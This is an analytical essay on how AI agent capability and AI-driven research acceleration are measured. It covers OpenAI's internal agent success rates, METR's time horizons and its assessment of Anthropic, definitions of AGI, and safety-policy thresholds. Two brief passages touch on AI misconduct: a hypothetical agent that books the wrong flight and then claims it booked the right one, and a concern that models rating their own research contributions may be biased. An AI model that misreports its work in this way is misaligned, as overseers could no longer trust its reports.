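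The November report uses a longer data series and an updated method. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, coding agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A success means the agent finished without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

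The rates differ greatly between kinds of work. In the table, the figures for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
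| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Because of this spread, the overall rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers ask agents only to monitor training runs and to write code for running finished models. If monitoring grows from 30% of the requests to 70%, overall success rises from 41% to 63% with no change in the agents. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. According to its September report, technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, had grown notably since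 January. That would raise the overall rate, but researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower it.

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The records show that a month later, its agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. Both statements can be true, because the definition of an intern allows for human direction and doesn't specify a success rate.

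### Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from Google's chart and about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data. He raises OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these with the 80% horizons he calculates from the companies' models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that five index points double the horizon. The results are 33 times OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times Google's, which implies benchmark-based horizons of roughly 8.8 and 6.2 hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario, which its authors have since updated, is off by a factor of more than 100.

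He also argues that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly than METR's trend. If he is right on both points, forecasts that extend METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do alone inside an AI company, and will overstate it more over time.

### The gap at a 50% success rate

Naam uses an 80% success rate, and the gap is much smaller at 50%. We can make a rough estimate from OpenAI's two bands by treating all tasks in a band as having the length of its geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for the first band and 5.7 hours for the second.

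In October the odds of success were 46 to 54, or 0.85, in the first band and 35 to 65, or 0.54, in the second. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplied the odds by 0.63. Going the other way, the odds reach 1 (a 50% chance) when the task is 0.35 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours:

50% horizon = 2.8 / 2^0.35 ≈ 2.2 hours

The odds reach 4 (an 80% chance) when the task is 3.37 doublings shorter:

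80% horizon = 170 minutes / 2^3.37 ≈ 16 minutes

The second result matches Naam's figure, but he reached it by adjusting OpenAI's number upwards, so the agents' unadjusted record on short tasks must be somewhat worse than this line suggests.

The next table compares these horizons with METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview and with estimates from capability indices. The 80% index estimate follows from Naam's ratio, and the 50% estimate is Todd's 30 to 40 hours, again treated as a 50% horizon.

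| Success rate | OpenAI's real work | Mythos Preview on METR's suite | Ratio | Index estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 min | 4 h | 15 | 8.8 h | 33 |
| 50% | 2.2 h | at least 16 h | at least 7 | 30–40 h | 14–18 |

In both comparisons, the ratio falls by about half when the required success rate drops from 80% to 50%. The exact ratios mean little because they compare different models from different companies. The ratio falls because agents at OpenAI fail many short tasks but still complete a fair share of long ones, so their success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer. Their 80% horizon mostly reflects the failures on short tasks.

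The growth rate depends even more on the success rate. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. Over the seven months to October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it only every 19 months. OpenAI's agents seem to be falling far behind METR's trend at 80% success, as Naam says, but they are nearly keeping up with it at 50%.

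### Unclear and impossible requests

A researcher might ask an agent to fix a training run without saying which run, or to speed up a program that can't be made any faster. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but they come up in real work, where they limit an agent's success rate. If one request in five were impossible, a perfect agent would score only 80%, and an agent that sometimes failed on the possible requests would score below 80% even on very short tasks.

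We can see how much this could matter by dividing OpenAI's success rates by the share of requests that are possible and repeating the calculation.

| Impossible requests | 50% horizon in October | Its doubling time | 80% horizon in October | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 h | 5.0 months | 16 min | 19 months |
| 10% | 3.0 h | 4.4 months | 26 min | 9 months |
| 20% | 4.1 h | 3.9 months | 44 min | 6 months |

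If 20% of requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 2.7 times as long, an increase far too small to explain a 33-fold gap. Naam has already made an adjustment of this kind and writes that the remaining uncertainty hardly affects his conclusions.

The effect on growth is larger. As agents improve, a larger share of their remaining failures are on requests that nobody could have satisfied, and these hold down the 80% horizon most. If 20% of requests were impossible, the doubling time at 80% success would fall from 19 months to six. Slow growth at 80% is therefore weak evidence that the agents themselves are improving slowly. The calculation can't establish the true doubling time, because it uses only two bands and extends them to much shorter tasks.

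### Whose time the estimates measure

METR measures task length by how long a skilled newcomer takes, but OpenAI researchers usually know the code they work on. In a small comparison by METR, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Naam mentions a difference of up to tenfold and concludes that it can't explain a 33-fold or 41-fold gap.

Familiarity could account for most of the gap, however. If newcomers took ten times as long as insiders, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer 2.7 hours, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about three. At 50% success, the same adjustment would reduce the gap with the index estimate to a factor of less than two. Familiarity probably also saves proportionally more time on short tasks, because a newcomer has to learn how the project works before doing anything, which would help explain why the gap is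 wider at 80% success, where the tasks are shorter.

This explanation assumes that OpenAI's estimates reflect insiders' time, but the September report describes them only as the time "a human would take". If the estimates already reflect a competent newcomer's time, familiarity explains none of the gap.

OpenAI could test the time estimates by drawing a random sample of delegated tasks and paying both outside engineers and its own staff to do them without AI. Even a few dozen tasks would show whether the estimates are closer to the outside engineers' times or the staff's, and how large the errors are.

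### Which tasks researchers delegate

People choose which tasks to give agents, so the records aren't a random sample of their work. Some people keep the hardest tasks for themselves because explaining them would take too long, which makes agents look better than they would on all the work. Others do simple two-minute fixes themselves for the same reason, which leaves some of the agents' easiest successes out of the records.

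People are more willing to delegate hard tasks when trying takes little effort. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at the same time. Someone with an idle agent might give it a task with a one-in-four chance of success, since she would lose only a few minutes if it failed. Such attempts lower the success rate, although they make her more productive.

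An agent that needs help can still succeed. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. If the same were true of the November data, agents that finish 35% of such tasks alone would finish about 70% if helped when needed. This is only a rough estimate, because the two reports use different methods. A researcher may also intervene because she has changed her mind, or because correcting the agent is quicker than waiting for it to find its own mistake. Nobody interrupts METR's agents, so they can recover from mistakes that would count against an agent at OpenAI.

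### Success as judged by a model

An AI judge seems more likely to accept bad work than to reject good work. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators did. TechRadar reports that at OpenAI, too, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier missed many of these mistakes, the agents' real horizons would be even shorter and the gap with benchmarks wider.

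Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes could also make the measured success rate wrong. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome, and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70. The true success rate could be as low as 32%, if every uncertain task failed, or as high as 62%, if every one succeeded. Uncertain outcomes are probably common in research, where a researcher may abandon a line of work without saying whether the agent's code was right.

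### Benchmark horizons that nobody measured

The 33-fold gap also depends on an 8.8-hour benchmark horizon that METR didn't measure. The longest 80% horizon Naam gives from METR's own chart is four hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's real-work figure. The other 1.1 doublings are a prediction from the index for newer models.

Newer models probably have longer horizons than Mythos Preview, so 15 may be too low. But the five-point rule fits individual models poorly at 80% success. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a five-point gain came with only half a doubling. If that slower rate applied here, the benchmark horizon would be about six hours and the gap about 22.

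These corrections multiply. If the benchmark horizon is six hours and newcomers take five times as long as insiders, a four- to fivefold gap remains, but if newcomers take 18 times as long, the gap almost disappears. But if the judge is lenient, the real gap could be larger than Naam thinks.

His main explanation, that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, is therefore probably right but hard to quantify. It fits the low scores on *OSWORLD 2.0*, where agents lose track of conditions and new information, and METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass automatic tests. But OpenAI's records don't show that messiness alone makes agents 33 times less capable.

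### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's reports mostly count tasks, while METR tried to measure how much faster a company's models improve because the company uses AI. Infobae reports that METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models.

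METR saw scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, spending on agents, counts of code changes and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. This list comes from METR's report, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

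In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

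METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year the company made about as much progress on this measure as in the previous two. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

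The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.7 without the newest data, in its technical report on Haiku 5.5. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

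Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considers this number very uncertain. Anthropic's pace of 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have reached a pace of about 1.2 without the extra help from AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6.

Accurate descriptions of the same evidence can leave readers with very different impressions of such a speed-up. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR used the private version of that report to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one indicator.

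### Why 12-fold productivity is weak evidence

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the estimate was about half that. METR gave these estimates little weight because they came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which people answered with little effort. METR's 2025 trial had already shown that programmers can believe AI is speeding them up while it slows them down.

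Even accurate answers would not mean that Anthropic develops models 12 times as fast. Suppose that half the time on a project goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for experiments that AI doesn't affect:

speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

If AI made half of a project's work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would run less than twice as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would run only twice as fast. The even split is invented, but it shows that a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company.

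Counts of code have a similar problem. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The assumption that the new code is as good and as concise is doubtful, because agents can write long code as easily as short code.

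Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so any bias in how they judge their own contributions would affect the result. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from this data and expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. But six months of growth from almost nothing is weak evidence of when Claude will lead the last and hardest parts of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

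### Other explanations of the acceleration

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up to the best models, which is easier than moving ahead of them. OpenAI's figures give this some support. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the best models overall since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster, although its researchers also use agents heavily. The two companies' indices and comparison periods differ, so the contrast with Anthropic's factor of 1.9 is only suggestive.

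The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the change. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found that two straight lines describe the recent acceleration well, one for reasoning models and a less steep one for non-reasoning models. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it includes some non-reasoning models. Part of the later speed-up could come from the switch to reasoning models, with no further acceleration since.

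Greater spending may also explain the speed-up. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think a large part of it probably came from investing money and other resources at a faster rate. They don't settle how much AI contributed. METR, by contrast, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company can increase its spending on staff, data, experiments and AI agents as well as on training compute. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. An economist might count this increase as higher spending, while METR might count the resulting progress as an effect of AI. The distinction matters for forecasts because a company can't increase its budget at the same rate forever, but better agents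 may do more work for the same money.

### How agents that often fail can speed up research

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled can be consistent with agents failing more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, because a researcher doesn't need reliable agents if she can recognise their failures with little effort.

Suppose she has four tasks that would each take her three hours. She gives them to four agents, and each has a 46% chance of success. She spends 20 minutes per task on instructions and checking, then does the failed ones herself from the beginning. On average this takes:

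4 × 1/3 + 4 × 0.54 × 3 ≈ 7.8 hours

She would have needed 12 hours working alone, so the agents make her about one and a half times as fast. If instructing the agents and checking their work took more than 83 minutes per task, using them would slow her down. The gain could be larger if a failed attempt leaves her with usable code, or if agents run experiments she would not have had time for.

An agent with a real-work 80% horizon of 16 minutes can therefore save a researcher several hours a day. It still can't be left alone with a day's work, though the forecasts Naam criticises predicted that agents soon could be. METR estimated how fast people and agents together improve a company's models, so Naam could be right about those forecasts even if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled.

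## What experts mean by human-level AI, and how disputes about it go wrong

Naam and the forecasters he criticises are arguing about the same chart, but people who predict when AI will reach human level often have different events in mind. Changing the wording of the question can move the predicted date by decades.

### All tasks, or all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what 2,778 of them said in autumn 2023. The survey asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. It asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast reached an even chance only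 in 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart, but suggest several possible reasons. People who got the occupation question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Considering specific jobs may well have made them answer more cautiously. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

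Specialists can make that last mistake too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts had told respondents to ignore the time companies need to adopt AI, but a reader who relied on the review would think the 2116 estimate included it.

The forecast for all tasks also conflicts with the forecasts for single tasks. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. That is three years after the date they forecast for machines doing every task better than people. Respondents could easily miss the conflict because each saw only four of the 39 single tasks.

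The forecasts even depend on the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of success within fixed periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about all tasks, answers in the first form put a 50% chance 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts gives the two forms equal weight, so 2047 is partly a compromise between them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates depend on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

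AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for all tasks had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098, still 56 years apart. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at these venues. The answers are also old for this field, since they date from the month OpenAI released o1, which has a 39-minute horizon.

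### Stricter and looser definitions

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts a different question. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

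The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) in 2047.

People may quote this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the condition. If there is a 20% chance that it never happens this century, an overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. Accounting for the condition therefore makes the date roughly seven years later, though this is only approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

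The question also concerns what the panel will say, which is easy to confuse with what will happen. A comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute reworded an earlier result after criticism. The original wording read as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of that progress. If every expert were certain of that split, the answer would still be 23%, though none would expect most of the panel to choose "rapid".

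The forecasting site Metaculus avoids such questions of opinion by listing specific tests. Its question on "weakly general AI" was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system has to pass a Turing test (in which judges chat with a machine and try to tell it from a person), work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, beat three-quarters of students on the SAT maths section, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The criteria describe all four as easy for a typical college-educated person.

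The other question, on the "first general AI", has harder tests, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* also uses. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a model Ferrari when given suitable robotic hardware, average 90% on exam questions from many fields, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

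On 20 June 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were June 2028 for the weaker system and February 2033 for the stronger one. In a later count, with more forecasters, the medians were September 2027 and November 2030. The table uses the medians from the later count and the 2024 results from AI Impacts.

| Event | What AI has to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
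| All occupations | every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| The expert panel's AGI | outperform the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Weakly general AI | pass tests in conversation, pronouns and school maths, and learn a video game | September 2027 |
| First general AI | pass a harder conversation test, build a model car, answer exam questions and write programs | November 2030 |

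The Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI 20 years before the panel expects AGI, even though only Metaculus requires a robot. The two groups are different people, but they also use different standards. One demonstration with a model car is enough for Metaculus, while the panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals at nearly everything they do, in every office job.

Some researchers think AGI already exists, if it is defined loosely enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said such a system exists, and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is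 small, and "a wide range" of tasks is a much lower bar than "every task".

### Definitions that give a score

Two well-known papers replace the yes-or-no question of whether an AI is human-level with a scale. One of them, *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "Virtuoso" system reaches at least the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. The paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and found that no system had reached Competent AGI.

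On this scale, the expert panel's 2050 forecast is for something close to Expert AGI. A company that announces AGI might mean a Competent system, in which case the announcement would not contradict the panel's forecast.

A current model's rating depends on which tasks the rater includes. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% on GDPval would suggest at least the Competent level, but its 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index might not even qualify it as Emerging.

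*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and vision, each counting for 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, meaning it couldn't remember in one session what it had learned in an earlier one.

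The areas missing from a 57% score may matter more than their weight suggests, so the score may not mean that a system is more than halfway to AGI. A system that was perfect in nine areas but had no long-term memory would score 90%. If the museum replaced its registrar with that system, it would forget every morning which lender had changed her mind the day before, unless somebody gave it good notes. In assessing such failures, Morris and colleagues would compare the system with skilled adults across tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues would ask which underlying ability is missing.

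### Wildeford and Marcus on the METR chart

A dispute can also go wrong when both people are discussing the same result. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the chart. Marcus, who reports the remark, took it to mean that nobody could measure the limits of AI capabilities any more. Marcus called this concern a red herring, because Mythos had reached the top of the chart only at a 50% success rate.

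Wildeford was right that the task suite is too short to measure the 50% horizon, as METR's warning about figures above 16 hours confirms. Marcus was also right that it leaves plenty of room to measure the 80% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute put Mythos's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, somewhat less than Naam's figure and far below the length of the longest tasks.

Marcus adds that a 95% standard would leave even more headroom. Mythos would look weaker by that standard, but Kwa's doubts about measuring a 99% horizon also apply at 95%. Requiring more reliability avoids the shortage of long tasks but makes errors in the short ones matter more.

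Marcus also argues against several claims that Wildeford, at least in Marcus's account, didn't make. These arguments could all be true even if Mythos had broken the chart. Marcus says the chart doesn't show that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He thinks much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from bigger models. He also compares people who extend the trend indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects this to continue until college.

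Marcus and Wildeford do seem to disagree about whether losing the 50% measurement matters. It matters little to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because half the work would be wrong, but it matters a lot to someone worried about hackers, because a hacker can try many times and needs only one success. Marcus's article is about whether AI will soon replace people, while Wildeford's remark, as Marcus explains it, is about whether we would know how capable AI is.

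The headroom at 80% may also run out soon. Before METR added Mythos, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos almost reached that figure with more than seven months to go. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months, it would pass 16 hours in early 2027.

Marcus also made a testable prediction that Mythos would complete under 20% of the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, completed 15.8%, which fits his upper figure but doesn't test Mythos itself. Wildeford could have accepted the prediction without changing his mind about the chart.

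### What the authors of two rival forecasts agreed on

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI transforming the world within years, once it automates AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Some of these authors attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November, the five authors named here and the researcher Nicholas Carlini published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

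They reached this much agreement partly by defining their main term. In the statement, "strong AGI" means AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

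Both sides also thought it possible that AI would outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. Neither side would be much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't book London by mistake and then claim to have booked Paris. Both sides expected AI to be useful wherever a person can check its work, and agreed that it should not control critical systems. They supported independent audits, more openness from AI companies and more expertise in government.

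The remaining disagreements were mostly about what would follow from high benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor *construct validity*, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. An AI could fix benchmark bugs better than any human and still not be able to replace a software engineer. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts a gap between scores and usefulness but puts it smaller. It treats RE-Bench and HCAST, the main sources of METR's longer tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

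Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a company could develop strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would need a long period of feedback from real-world use, which would limit the pace of development. Kokotajlo expected strong AGI in 2030, Larsen in 2033 and Lifland in 2035, so even they agreed that it would probably not arrive before 2029.

That agreement may not have lasted a year. Zvi, whose newsletter covers AI, reports that after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI is close to what the statement calls strong AGI, though the definitions differ.

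### Five kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are only about what words mean. Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who found this confusing because some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Two readers could argue about Lifland's forecast without realising that they have different events in mind.

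People can also disagree about *facts*, such as whether OpenAI's classifier misses many of the agents' mistakes. They may lack the data, but they agree on what data would settle the question. In a dispute about *the measure*, they disagree on how to collect or score the data, for example whether to require 50% or 80% success, whether to time newcomers or insiders, and whether equal gains on an index represent equal gains in ability (Lewis doubts that they do).

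Others accept a result but disagree about what it predicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before the same panel's date for AGI. Someone could accept both the tasks and the scores and still expect AGI soon after the first milestone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would make six years of progress in two. The estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Conditional questions like this show in advance how much a result would change someone's mind.

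Finally, people may agree on all the forecasts but disagree about *which errors do the most harm*. An employer may have to apologise to customers after trusting AI too early, or lose them to a competitor by waiting too long. Two employers who expect 5% of an agent's work to be wrong can therefore reasonably make different decisions.

To find out which kind of disagreement they have, two people can go through these steps and stop whenever the dispute disappears:

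1. Replace every disputed word with what each person means by it, including numbers where possible.
2. Ask whether there is an observation that both would accept as decisive. If so, they disagree about facts.
3. If not, ask which tasks, people or scoring rules each would change. This shows whether they disagree about the measure.
4. Assume that both accept the same result, and ask each to predict something else that they can check later.
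5. If the predictions match but the two still want to act differently, ask what each thinks would happen if the prediction were wrong.

They may need to go through all the steps, because one argument can contain several kinds of disagreement. For example, the joint statement says that before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed up the research as a whole, "but not dramatically so". A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Suppose one reader thinks this refutes the statement and another thinks it doesn't.

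The first step may be enough, because the statement gives no number for "dramatically". If one reader takes "dramatically" to mean a speed-up of at least one and a half times and the other takes it to mean tenfold, both can accept METR's estimate and be right by their own definitions.

If they agree on a threshold of 1.5, they may still disagree about the facts, because METR thinks the true figure could be as low as 1.3. The data Anthropic redacted might settle that. They could also disagree about the measure, since METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks. A reader who thinks research consists mainly of choosing good problems could accept the figure of 2 and still deny that research had sped up that much.

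Suppose two readers accept that AI research is going twice as fast. One agrees with Lifland, who moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027; METR's report was the biggest single reason for the forecasters' changes. The other shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view and could expect slow experiments and the need for real-world feedback to prevent much further acceleration. Each could predict Anthropic's pace in October 2027, measured in the same way, which would test their views much sooner than waiting to see whether strong AGI arrives.

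Two people who both put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 30% might still disagree about whether to pause AI development. One may think the consequences of being unprepared could not be reversed, while the other may think a pause would needlessly delay valuable medicines. Better measurements of Anthropic's pace would not resolve this. Zvi, who puts the chance somewhat below 50%, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

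## How measurement gaps affect risk assessment and policy

AI companies have promised to take specific precautions when their systems reach certain abilities, so a disagreement about measurement can determine which precautions they take. A company's safety policy usually sets *capability thresholds*, which describe dangerous things AI might become able to do, and pairs each one with safeguards. Some thresholds concern biological weapons, but the ones that depend most on the disputed measurements of pace concern AI that speeds up AI research.

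OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, warned that a model able to improve itself could set off a burst of progress that "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. For example, a company that needs two months to test a model for dangers would fall behind on testing if the next model were ready in one.

### What the thresholds leave undefined

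Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold for AI research. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions:

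- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's aggregate capabilities.
- The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

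Doubling the overall rate of AI progress requires more than doubling the rate of algorithmic progress, unless computing power also grows faster. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is normally three years of algorithmic progress.

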